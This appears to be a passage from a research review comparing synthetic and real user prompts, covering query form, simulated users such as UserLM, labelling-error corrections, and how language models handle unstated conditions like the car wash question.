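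### Searching a Danish encyclopedia

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared the form of real and synthetic queries in more detail. They took 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose search system finds relevant articles and has a language model write an answer from them. They also made three synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from encyclopedia articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewrote each of those queries as a keyword phrase for the second set and as a natural question for the third.

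| | Real | GPT-5.2 output | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One to three words | 27.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0.6% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentence | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

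GPT-5.2's prompt included real queries as examples of style, but the queries the model wrote were still three times as long on average. The prompt also required every query to be "fully self-contained", and the model evidently followed that instruction more closely than the examples.

The keyword set shows that developers can match the average length of real queries by asking for short ones, but nearly all the queries they get are brief in the same way. Real users typed more very short queries and more long ones, and less than half of what they typed was in keyword style.

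A short query isn't necessarily underspecified. The real query *Menneskets anatomi* ("Human anatomy") is enough to find the right encyclopedia article. If someone sent the same two words to a chatbot, it would be unclear whether they wanted a summary, a diagram or help with an exam. The 21% figure therefore describes how people write in one search box, and we can't treat the other 79% as incomplete.

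Hussain and Nielbo, who were mainly interested in cost, conclude that synthetic queries make a language model's help with the search look necessary more than 90% of the time, when only 27.8% of real queries need it. But the two percentages measure different things. The best ordinary search found nothing for 27.8% of the real queries, and the same search found nothing for about 21% to 38% of the synthetic ones, depending on the set. Real and synthetic queries differ much more clearly in form than in how often the search needed help.

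*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that people used fewer words, in a smaller comparison of 51 human search queries with 31 from two language models. Real prompts are therefore shorter than synthetic ones in search but longer in Zhao and colleagues' chatbot data. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, since the writing model was told to produce one or two sentences for Alpaca but to be complete for the encyclopedia. Another reason is that people paste documents into chatbots but not usually into search boxes.

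Fragments are also scarce in synthetic dialogue. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared recorded conversations between children and adults with ones GPT-4 wrote. Fragments made up 31–46% of the recorded utterances and less than 5% of the synthetic ones, although the vocabulary was similar. The exception was dialogue with a two-year-old, where 30% of GPT-4's utterances were fragments, so it could produce them when the character would obviously speak that way. Speech contains more fragments than typing does, so the gap is probably smaller for chatbot prompts.

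### Words that only the answer would reveal

A synthetic prompt can also contain knowledge that the user wouldn't have. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) calls this answer-side intrusion. In its example, the searcher has a friend who visited the UK during the mad cow disease outbreak and is worried about their health. Someone who knows only this might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using terms that the searcher would normally learn from the search results.

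The researchers looked for such terms in queries written for 100 descriptions of a search need. Crowd workers had already written 10,835 queries from these descriptions, without seeing any search results, and eight language models now wrote another 77,004. The researchers split the models' queries into concepts, meaning single words or short phrases, and flagged a concept as a possible intrusion if it met four conditions:

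- The description doesn't mention it.
- None of the crowd workers used it for that description.
- It is prominent in documents that meet the search need.
- It isn't a generic term.

Flagged concepts made up 7.4% of all non-generic concepts. With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of queries contained at least one flagged concept. Telling the model to avoid unsupported terms reduced this share to 20.7%, while asking it to write as an expert raised it to 41.5%.

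The flag is imprecise. Three people checked 220 flagged concepts and judged that a typical searcher would have to research 45.5% of them. A searcher might know another 45% but would be unlikely to put them in a first query. In the remaining cases, the description supported the concept but the automatic matching missed it. If we count only the concepts that need research, true intrusions were about 3% of the total. The method also can't show that models do this more often than people, because a concept doesn't count as an intrusion if even one crowd worker used it.

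When a model writes instruction data, its own knowledge may make a request more specific than the user could have made it. Someone might tell a chatbot that their knee hurts on the stairs, whereas a model with medical knowledge might write a request for exercises for patellofemoral pain.

Methods that start from a document may increase the risk. When Ma and colleagues showed the models excerpts from relevant documents, the flagged share rose from 6.8% to 8.0%. Most of the intrusion occurred without any documents, so it must have come largely from the models' training.

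### What human readers notice

The closest thing to a direct test is *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026), which compares real prompts on six political topics, taken from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with two synthetic sets. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one set after seeing 20 real prompts on each topic. The other set came from templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?"

Three people ranked the prompts in each of 120 sets by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set had one prompt of every kind. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25 and Claude's 1.26, and templated prompts came last with 1.53. The guidelines listed underspecification and typos as possible signs of a human author, so the readers had no reason to favour polished prompts.

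In a second task, two people identified each prompt's topic, the user's political stance, and whether the user wanted information, an opinion or help with writing. The table shows how well their answers agreed with the intended ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Real prompts | Claude's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Kind of help wanted | 0.49 | 0.82 |
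| Political stance | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The readers found it much harder to tell what kind of help real users wanted. They agreed almost completely on requests for writing help (0.97), but much less on requests for information (0.40) or opinions (0.27). A question like "Is nuclear power the answer to climate change?" could be a request for either information or an opinion.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. Claude received the intended purpose before it wrote each synthetic prompt, but a model and the researcher had to infer the purpose of each real prompt afterwards. If they guessed wrong, a reader who understood the prompt correctly would appear to be mistaken.

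The result for topic is the opposite. Chalkidis notes that some of Claude's prompts about geopolitical conflicts were underspecified, and agreement on the topic of its opinion prompts was only 0.81. A model with real prompts to imitate can evidently leave out even details that real users make clear.

Models also write ambiguous requests by accident. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) examined short requests written by models to train software that sorts users' messages by purpose. It used a measure based on sentence similarity, which classed more than 40% of the requests from one small model, Mistral 7B, as ambiguous on one dataset and less than 20% on the others. The share fell as the researchers added examples to the prompt.

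Accidental ambiguity in synthetic prompts may not resemble the ambiguity in people's requests. *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025) tested models on instructions for building arrangements of objects. When an arrangement repeated the same objects, ambiguous references were among the main sources of error with human instructions. With synthetic instructions, the most common error was a mismatched element. Error counts compare the instructions only indirectly, because they also depend on which instructions the models find difficult.

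### Are real users more varied?

More varied users should produce more varied requests. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that whether real users differ more than invented ones depends on how researchers choose the users. They had a model extract statements about each user from their conversations, such as "user is a Java developer", and measured how much the statements differed between users. A uniform sample from WildChat scored 0.656. Three synthetic datasets scored 0.649, 0.689 and 0.706, so two of the three were more diverse than the real sample.

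The researchers explain that many WildChat users talk only about coding and that many others use the chatbot very little. They filtered the users and selected 5,000 for diversity, and this set scored 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic sets. It would be useful for training or testing a model on varied users, but not for estimating how common a type of request is, because selecting for diversity changes how often each type appears.

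The score measures who the users seem to be rather than how they phrase requests, so two datasets could have the same score and very different shares of underspecified requests. A human check of the extracted statements is more suggestive, because people accepted fewer of those from real conversations. The model often generalised too far, such as by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Real users may reveal less about themselves, or reveal it less plainly. However, the synthetic conversations came from datasets built for personalisation research, so they may make users' traits unusually easy to find.

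### The missing count

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues came close to a direct count of underspecified requests in *Fixing It in Post* (2025). They had Llama 3.3 rate requests in two large training mixtures on Magpie's quality scale, which runs from "very poor" to "excellent". In the Tülu 3 mixture, 11% of requests were rated poor or very poor, which they attribute to missing context or unclear instructions. The figure was 8.5% for SmolTalk, a mixture with a large share of Magpie-style synthetic conversations.

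Both mixtures combine several sources, so these figures don't compare real requests with synthetic ones. WildChat supplied about 94,000 of the examples in Tülu 3, and roughly 101,000 examples in the whole mixture got low ratings, so the share of WildChat requests with low ratings could be almost anything. Djuhera and colleagues have published their labels, so anyone could calculate a separate rate for each source.

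Such a calculation would have to account for the type of task. Only 0.6% of the maths requests in Tülu 3 got low ratings, compared with 27.9% of the requests for advice, and much of the mixture's synthetic data is maths. A Qwen model rated far more of the same requests "excellent", so the ratings also depend on which model gives them. A single quality score can't separate missing information from ambiguity or clumsy wording.

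A better study would proceed as follows:

1. Draw opening messages at random from at least two conversation logs, with one message per user, and from several synthetic sets, including an unfiltered one.
2. Mix the messages together and hide their sources from the labellers.
3. Label indirect form, missing information and ambiguity separately, using the same written definitions throughout.
4. Report the shares for each type of task as well as overall.
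5. Test the labellers on requests for which the correct label is already known.

The samples should also be larger than in most existing work. With 1,000 requests from each source, an observed ratio of 0.25 would be compatible with a true ratio of about 0.20 to 0.31, a much narrower range than 200 requests from each would give.

The test in step 5 can follow the method in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026). The researchers made underspecified variants of complete queries, so they knew exactly what each one was missing. Two of them then checked that each variant lacked the intended information, kept the rest and still sounded natural. They revised 6% of the variants to sound more natural and 8% to obscure technical terms properly.

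People should do at least some of the labelling. When Ma and colleagues had language models judge which concepts a searcher would need to research, the models agreed closely with one another but only modestly with people, so agreement among models is weak evidence that their labels are right.

Hidden constraints need a different method because the text doesn't state them. Researchers could ask chatbot users, soon after a conversation, what they had expected but not said. Synthetic requests have no user to ask, so the closest equivalent would be to show people both real and synthetic requests and have them list what they would expect of a good response.

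### How label errors distort the comparison

False alarms alone can hide part of a real gap, as the example in the first section showed. Real labellers also miss some incomplete requests, and one formula covers both errors. Let s be the true share of incomplete requests, c the proportion of incomplete requests that the labeller catches, and f the proportion of complete requests that it wrongly flags. Then

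flagged share = s·c + (1 − s)·f.

Suppose that 40% of the requests in a log and 10% of those in a synthetic set are incomplete, and that the labeller catches 80% of the incomplete requests and wrongly flags 10% of the complete ones. The results are:

- **Log:** 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.38
- **Synthetic set:** 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17

The labeller therefore flags 38% of the log requests and 17% of the synthetic ones, which raises the ratio of the synthetic rate to the log rate from 0.25 to 0.45. The log figure is nearly right because the missed requests and false alarms almost cancel out. In the synthetic set, more than half of the flagged requests are false alarms.

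A labeller that rarely flags requests distorts the ratio about as much. In Herlihy and colleagues' test, GPT-4 caught 14% of critical requests and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. A labeller with those error rates would flag about 7% of the log and 3% of the synthetic set, a ratio of 0.47.

Researchers who know the error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (c − f).

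For the first labeller, this gives (0.38 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.40 for the log and (0.17 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 0.10 for the synthetic set.

The correction fails if researchers assume that the labeller's error rates are the same for both sources when they differ. Suppose that 25% of requests are incomplete in both sources and the labeller catches 80% of them in each. If typos and fragments lead it to wrongly flag 20% of the complete requests in the log, but it flags only 5% of the tidier complete requests in the synthetic set, it will label 35% of the log and 24% of the synthetic set as incomplete. The synthetic set would then seem to have a smaller share of incomplete requests, even though the shares are equal. Researchers therefore need to include both real and synthetic wording in the test requests in step 5 and calculate separate error rates for each.

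## Do simulated users hold back information as real users do?

Simulated users mostly don't hold back information as real users do. Language models that play the user tend to write more than people do and volunteer more about their supposed circumstances, even when researchers instruct them to hold back. Training a model on real users' messages changes this, but UserLM, an openly released model trained this way, looks too terse in some tests and too forthcoming in another. Much of the published evidence concerns politeness, spelling and other matters of tone, which don't reliably show whether a request is complete.

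A simulated user has a goal and sometimes a full set of details, unlike most models that write single synthetic prompts, so researchers can check how much of that information it gives the assistant.

### How a simulated user works

Developers use simulated users to test assistants in long conversations without paying people to take part. The simulated user is usually an ordinary assistant model with special instructions, and the conversation runs as follows:

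1. The researchers write a goal, such as planning a trip, and sometimes a short description of the person.
2. They put both into the model's instructions and have it write the user's first message.
3. They pass that message to the assistant under test and add its reply to the conversation.
4. The model writes the user's next message from the goal and the conversation so far.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model signals that the user is finished or the conversation reaches a set length.

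A model simulating a user has the goal in front of it at every step and can repeat it without effort, while a person has to remember a detail, realise that it matters and type it. Developers also train assistants to give exhaustive, well-organised answers, and this habit seems to carry over when the same model plays the user. Researchers try to counter it with instructions, often by telling the model that people make typos, are lazy because typing takes effort, and don't give everything at the start.

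Researchers can measure how much a simulated user withholds only if they gave it the details. If its goal is only a short summary, the model has to invent the details, so researchers can measure how much its messages contain but not how much it left out. But *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a model given every detail just repeated them, while one given no goal was hard to steer towards a task.

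### A model trained on users' messages

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM to write the user's messages in a conversation instead of the assistant's replies. They started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, removed near-duplicates (one template accounted for 81,196 conversations), and used 343,951 of the rest for training. GPT-4o summarised what the user was trying to do in each conversation. UserLM learned to produce each user message from that summary and the conversation up to that point, and to signal the end of the conversation after the last reply.

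The researchers measured how far a simulated user spreads out or rephrases its goal by calculating the word overlap between its messages and the goal, ignoring common words such as "the". They compared several models with the people who wrote the real messages in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Word overlap with the goal |
|---|---|
| People | 1.68% |
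| UserLM-8b | 2.69% |
| GPT-4o | 7.68% |
| UserLM-8b, if training starts from an assistant model | 8.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.66% |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant version | 23.95% |

The fourth row supports the idea that assistant training is part of the problem. The standard UserLM-8b starts from a version of Llama 3 with no assistant training. When the researchers instead started from the assistant version and trained it on the same user messages, the resulting model's overlap with the goal was more than three times as high.

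Low overlap doesn't prove that a user withheld anything, though. One of the examples GPT-4o received for writing summaries pairs the message "List to me 5 beautiful sights in Algeria" with a summary describing someone who wants recommendations of places to see in Algeria. The only content word they share is "Algeria", yet the message includes everything in the summary and adds a number. Because the summaries omit details on purpose, even a detailed message could have little overlap with its summary.

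The human figure is also low partly because the people never saw the goals, which GPT-4o wrote after their conversations had ended. When GPT-4o played the user, its instructions included the goal, worded by another copy of GPT-4o. UserLM-8b was also given the goals, so comparing its 2.69% with GPT-4o's 7.68% is fairer. The comparison shows that UserLM-8b copied less, but not whether it rephrased the goals or left information out.

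### What happens when UserLM plays the user

A second experiment came closer to measuring omission. Naous and colleagues took 65 tasks from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, each a maths word problem or a short programming exercise. They gave the simulated user the whole task and ran ten conversations per task, always with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant succeeded if any of its attempts was correct. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did.

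The tasks come divided into separate pieces of information, so the researchers could have another model check which pieces the user ever mentioned. The results differ sharply between the two types of task:

| | Maths: GPT-4o as user | Maths: UserLM-8b as user | Code: GPT-4o as user | Code: UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information mentioned | 97% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| Assistant's success | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

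Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary, so UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of what the assistant needed, and it isn't surprising that the assistant often failed. Maths made up about a third of the tasks but, calculated from the averages, accounted for about 70% of the overall fall.

In the coding tasks, the two simulated users mentioned almost the same amount of information, so missing information can't easily explain the smaller fall there. In 46% of its coding conversations, UserLM-8b added a demand that wasn't in the task, such as a new name for a function or a ban on certain built-in functions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. An assistant that tried to meet these demands may have done worse on the original task.

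Naous and colleagues call the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with real users, but no people took part in this experiment, so it doesn't show which score is more realistic. They also discarded any UserLM-8b message of more than 25 words and had the model try again, because they had noticed that longer messages tended to reveal the whole problem. Some of the withholding therefore came from this rule rather than from what the model had learned. A person who wanted the answer to a maths problem would probably supply a missing number once the assistant's reply was clearly wrong.

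### Replaying a thousand real conversations

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, directly compared simulated users with people. They selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user spent at least four turns on one task. The conversations covered 16 areas, including health, travel, job applications and song writing. A model summarised each user's task in fewer than 20 words, and seven simulated users attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

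The researchers compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions. Two concern what users do (their aims and feedback), three what they bring to the conversation (emotion, personal details and knowledge), and three the text itself (length, language and errors). Three of the models played the user twice for each task, once as "a human user" and once with a persona that fitted the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes. The last column below is the average number of words divided by the average number of turns.

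| User | Words per conversation | Turns | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 7.0 | 21 |
| UserLM | 90 | 7.4 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 4.3 | 72 |
| Gemma 3 with persona | 412 | 5.2 | 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 7.0 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini with persona | 524 | 6.3 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 5.0 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2 with persona | 2,102 | 7.0 | 300 |

Every prompted model wrote at least twice as much as real people, although its instructions described users as lazy typists who split information across turns. Adding the persona made all three models write more, and GPT-5.2's output more than tripled. A real patient just diagnosed with diabetes may ask a question without mentioning the diagnosis, but a model given the same fact in its instructions seems to include it in what it writes.

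Extra words may just be greetings or repetition, so the results on personal details are more informative. Liu and colleagues had a model record whether users mentioned things like their age, health, relationships or plans, and a manual check of 540 labels found 21 errors. Simulated users tended to disclose more than real ones, and often mentioned invented relationships, past activities and plans. The persona also increased this difference. On a measure where 0 means that real and simulated users disclosed the same mix of details, GPT-5.2 scored 58 without a persona and 92 with one. UserLM was closest to real users, at 23.

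UserLM is an exception to the pattern because its 90 words are well below the human average. But Liu and colleagues kept the rule limiting each UserLM message to 3 to 25 words, which excludes the long messages that real users sometimes send. UserLM was also trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations, which gave it an advantage in matching them.

Real users sometimes gave more information than UserLM did. People working on job applications mentioned past clients and colleagues, but UserLM did not. In a medical example, the real user gave a full case history, including blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and the results of a chest examination. UserLM had only a one-line summary of the task and invented a 13-year-old boy with a panic attack and three symptoms. Real users can paste in material that a simulated user doesn't have, so a simulator that is always brief will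 miss some of the longest and most complete requests.

### When people and models have the same details

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers and talking to the same AI agent. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. For each task, people and simulated users got the same written instructions, which set out what the customer wants and details such as a name or postcode, so both had the same information to share or leave out.

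They scored each simulated user on how it shared information, using the number of words per turn, the length of the opening message, the proportion of words in the first two turns, and the number of identifiers per turn, such as email addresses and order numbers. For each measure, with M as the model's value and H as the human value,

score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

Separate groups of people scored 97.9 against one another on average. The 27 general-purpose models scored between 55.7 and 88.9, so all of them shared information differently from people. Newer models didn't reliably score higher. GPT-4o scored 84.4 and GPT-5.1 scored 77.4, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1.

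This score doesn't show whether a model gives too much or too little information, because giving half as many identifiers as people loses as many points as giving twice as many. The separate measures are more useful. In a smaller experiment on 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into the first two turns, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and adopt other human habits, its figure fell to 38%. But it resembled people less overall, partly because it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as they did.

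Even the share of words in the first two turns is an imperfect measure, because it depends on how long the conversation lasts. If all turns were equally long, the first two would contain 67% of the words in a three-turn conversation but 25% in an eight-turn one. In one of the study's examples, a person took eight turns to return an air purifier and GPT-4o took three. Yet their opening messages contained the same information, that the purifier wasn't working well and they wanted to return it. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, both supplied them. The person typed only those two details, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. Most of the visible difference is in style, and some of the person's extra turns came after the agent failed to find the account.

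UserLM-8b did worse here than in the other two studies. It scored 50.8 for sharing information, below all 27 general-purpose models, and gave 4.8 identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. This count includes any string that looks like an identifier, so some may be repeated or invented. One likely reason for the poor result is that UserLM-8b was trained on short summaries, whereas τ-bench supplies every detail. Naous and colleagues had already observed that models tend to parrot a detailed goal. UserLM-8b also sometimes failed to stay in the user role and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

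The agent completed more tasks with most general-purpose models playing the customer than it did with people. Its completion rate was 63.6% with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never get truly frustrated. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The human conversations may also be more complete than those of ordinary customers, because the researchers kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions well enough to pass an automated check.

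### Politeness, questions and typos

Many of the clearest differences between simulated and real users are in tone. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each acting as the user in 18 of the shop tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o used words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of its turns, while people used them in 19.9% of theirs. It asked questions in 18.8% of its turns, compared with 9.8% for people.

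GPT-4o's messages weren't longer than people's, though. They averaged 13.4 words per turn, while the averages for different groups of people ranged from 11.2 to 14.8. In the replayed chatbot conversations, by contrast, the prompted models wrote roughly three to fourteen times as many words per turn as people. A shop task with a fixed script gives a model little to elaborate on, whereas an open task such as writing a song leaves room to invent background. Simulated users may therefore overshare mainly when the task is open-ended.

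The result on questions is more relevant than the result on politeness, since politeness doesn't make a request more complete. Some of the questions may be conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you exchange it?" If so, simulated users may make more indirect requests than people do, even though they leave out less information. The study counted all questions together, so its results can't be used to check this.

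Typos are another surface feature that models can imitate without withholding information. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.2 without a persona had an error rate of 9.9 on a grammar checker, close to the 9.2 for real users and far above the 2 or 3 for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o-mini. But it wrote more than four times as many words as real users. Its instructions mentioned both typos and laziness, and it evidently imitated the typos much better than the laziness.

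Simulated users differ from real ones in other ways, and a model could correct all of these faults and still tell the assistant everything. Liu and colleagues report that simulated users give too much positive feedback and express joy too often. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found them unrealistically positive and polite compared with people on a large Chinese video platform. Naous and colleagues ran messages through a detector of machine-written text, which rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human, UserLM-8b's 80%, and those of prompted assistants at most about 3%.

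Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user, and judged who had caused each failure. The user alone was responsible in 62% of the human conversations and 40% of the simulated ones. The researchers attribute the difference to ambiguity, misunderstandings and people carrying out only part of their instructions. Omitted details may explain some of the difference, but they don't report how many failures came from each cause, so that share is unknown.

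### Customers with real needs

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, used real conversations in which customers contacted businesses through a mobile app, in fields such as health care and cars. Unlike people who play a customer in an experiment, these customers were trying to solve problems of their own. The researchers showed annotators pairs of conversations, one with a real customer and one with a simulated customer who had the same profile, and asked which was real. When a general-purpose model played the customer, the annotators chose correctly more than 98% of the time. Their reasons included the simulated customers' overly regular language, excessive cooperation and overload of information.

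This evidence concerns information as well as tone, but it rests on the annotators' impressions. The study also measured one kind of disclosure directly, by recording whether customers gave the business their contact details. Real customers did so in 51% of the test conversations, though this figure partly reflects how the researchers balanced the test set. Five of the six general-purpose models did so less often (6% to 41%), and one did so more often (80%).

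A simulated user can therefore say too much about its situation and still withhold a phone number that a real customer would give. Giving a phone number also means agreeing to let the business call, so it isn't quite the same as including a detail that the assistant needs. But the result is evidence against the idea that simulated users are more open about everything.

The researchers then trained their own simulated customer, also called TRACER, in two stages. The first stage taught it to imitate real customers' messages, but this wasn't enough to make it disclose information as they do. Annotators could pick out the real customer only 62% of the time, yet TRACER gave contact details in just 12% of conversations. The second stage rewarded it for matching the course and outcome of real conversations. After that, it gave contact details in 50.5% of conversations, and annotators did no better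 than chance at picking out the real customer.

### How far customer service generalises

Three of these studies are set in customer service, which differs from ordinary chatbot use in ways that affect what people leave out. An airline or a shop needs a short, predictable list of facts, and its agent will ask for any that are missing. A customer who omits an order number therefore usually adds only one turn to the conversation. But someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter without naming the job may get a finished letter for the wrong job, because the chatbot doesn't have to ask.

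Participants in the two τ-bench studies also had every detail in writing. They didn't have to work out what was relevant and had no private reasons to hold anything back. Because the instructions stated what the customer wanted, participants had few latent preferences to discover and little reason to rely on hidden constraints. Real customers have all of these reasons to leave things out, so the experiments may well understate how much people omit. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to coding, research, medical or open-ended conversations.

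The replayed chatbot conversations cover a much wider range of tasks and come from people with their own reasons for asking, which makes them the better guide to everyday requests. However, nobody recorded what those people knew but didn't type. For a stronger test, researchers could recruit people who already have a task of their own, interview them beforehand to record the relevant facts and preferences, and give the same record to a simulated user. The researchers could then count how many of those details the real and simulated users each gave in the opening message, gave only when the assistant asked, or never gave.

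## How well do current models handle what users leave out?

Current models infer most unstated conditions when they only have to choose between two options, but they often fail to act on such conditions in longer tasks. When a request lacks a detail that nobody could infer, they usually guess without telling the user. Some of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, inferred users' circumstances much better than GPT-5.5 did in the same test.

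### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread across social media. The user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They don't mention that the car has to be there, because any reader would know. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Opper AI then tested 53 models and found only five that kept answering correctly when it repeated the question.

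Li and colleagues point out that a correct answer proves little about a model's reasoning. A model may tell a user to drive to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question of this kind. Changing the purpose of the trip distinguishes the two explanations. If the user only wants to buy a gift card there, walking makes sense, but a model that always chooses the safe answer will still say "drive".

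The researchers first examined seven open models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI, for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. For a car wash at distance d, they used the score

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive", and a score of 2.2 means the probability is about nine times as high. The distance ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, as it did in another question, about going to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near.

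If the need to bring the car settled the matter, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, in all seven models it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, and was lower by a roughly constant amount:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ between −2.0 and −10.1.

The unstated condition therefore counted against walking, but a short distance could outweigh it. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres in every phrasing of the question and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while hiding or changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects.

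GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, chose driving in every phrasing because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, not because it handled the condition differently. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it scored only +0.9 in favour of walking, so a shift of about −2.5 lowered the score to −1.6, which favours driving.

### The same question with and without the condition

To test commercial models, Li and colleagues wrote 100 short scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a few words. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't, so people prefer a different option in each version. Five people judged every version, and the researchers kept only scenarios on which at least four agreed.

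Ten models, as they were in July 2026, answered each version seven times. The table shows how often five of them chose the option that meets the condition.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
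| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

The difference is the best measure of whether a model's answer depends on the condition, because a model that always chose the cautious option would score 100% in both of the first two columns. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger difference than people did. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the same people's judgements were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

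All ten models applied a nonexistent condition more often than they missed a real one. Missing a real condition can be worse for the user. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, but someone who walks to the car wash to get their car washed has to go back for it.

Conditions like the one in the car wash question, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. On average, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time for these and at least 92% of the time for every other kind of condition. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

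Extra instructions didn't help much. The researchers tried three on each of four models: think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved the difference, by 4 points.

Current models often go along with impossible plans, even though they probably have the knowledge to spot the problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that combine an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, rejecting the plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but carried on in 44% of cases. When representative models were asked about the relevant fact on its own, they usually knew it.

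Wu and colleagues rewrote their requests until a strong model failed on them. The scores therefore measure how well models handle deliberately hard cases, not how often they make such mistakes in ordinary use, where most users have a plan that could work.

### Unstated conditions in a longer task

A model that picks the right option from two may still overlook an unstated condition when it has to carry out a task. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested this in *Implicit Intelligence* (February 2026) with 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two people can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The user doesn't mention that both people should hear all of the sound.

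The agent can find out what this involves by checking the phone's settings. The phone plays different sound in each ear, and the balance is set far to the right. The agent therefore has to connect the AirPods, switch to mono and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must also resume it.

Each task has at least three such criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets them all. The pass rates of some of the 16 models were:

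| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% |

GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of a task's criteria on average, so many of its failures were near misses. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted without looking at settings or calendars first. They also turned on a feature but not the settings it depends on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

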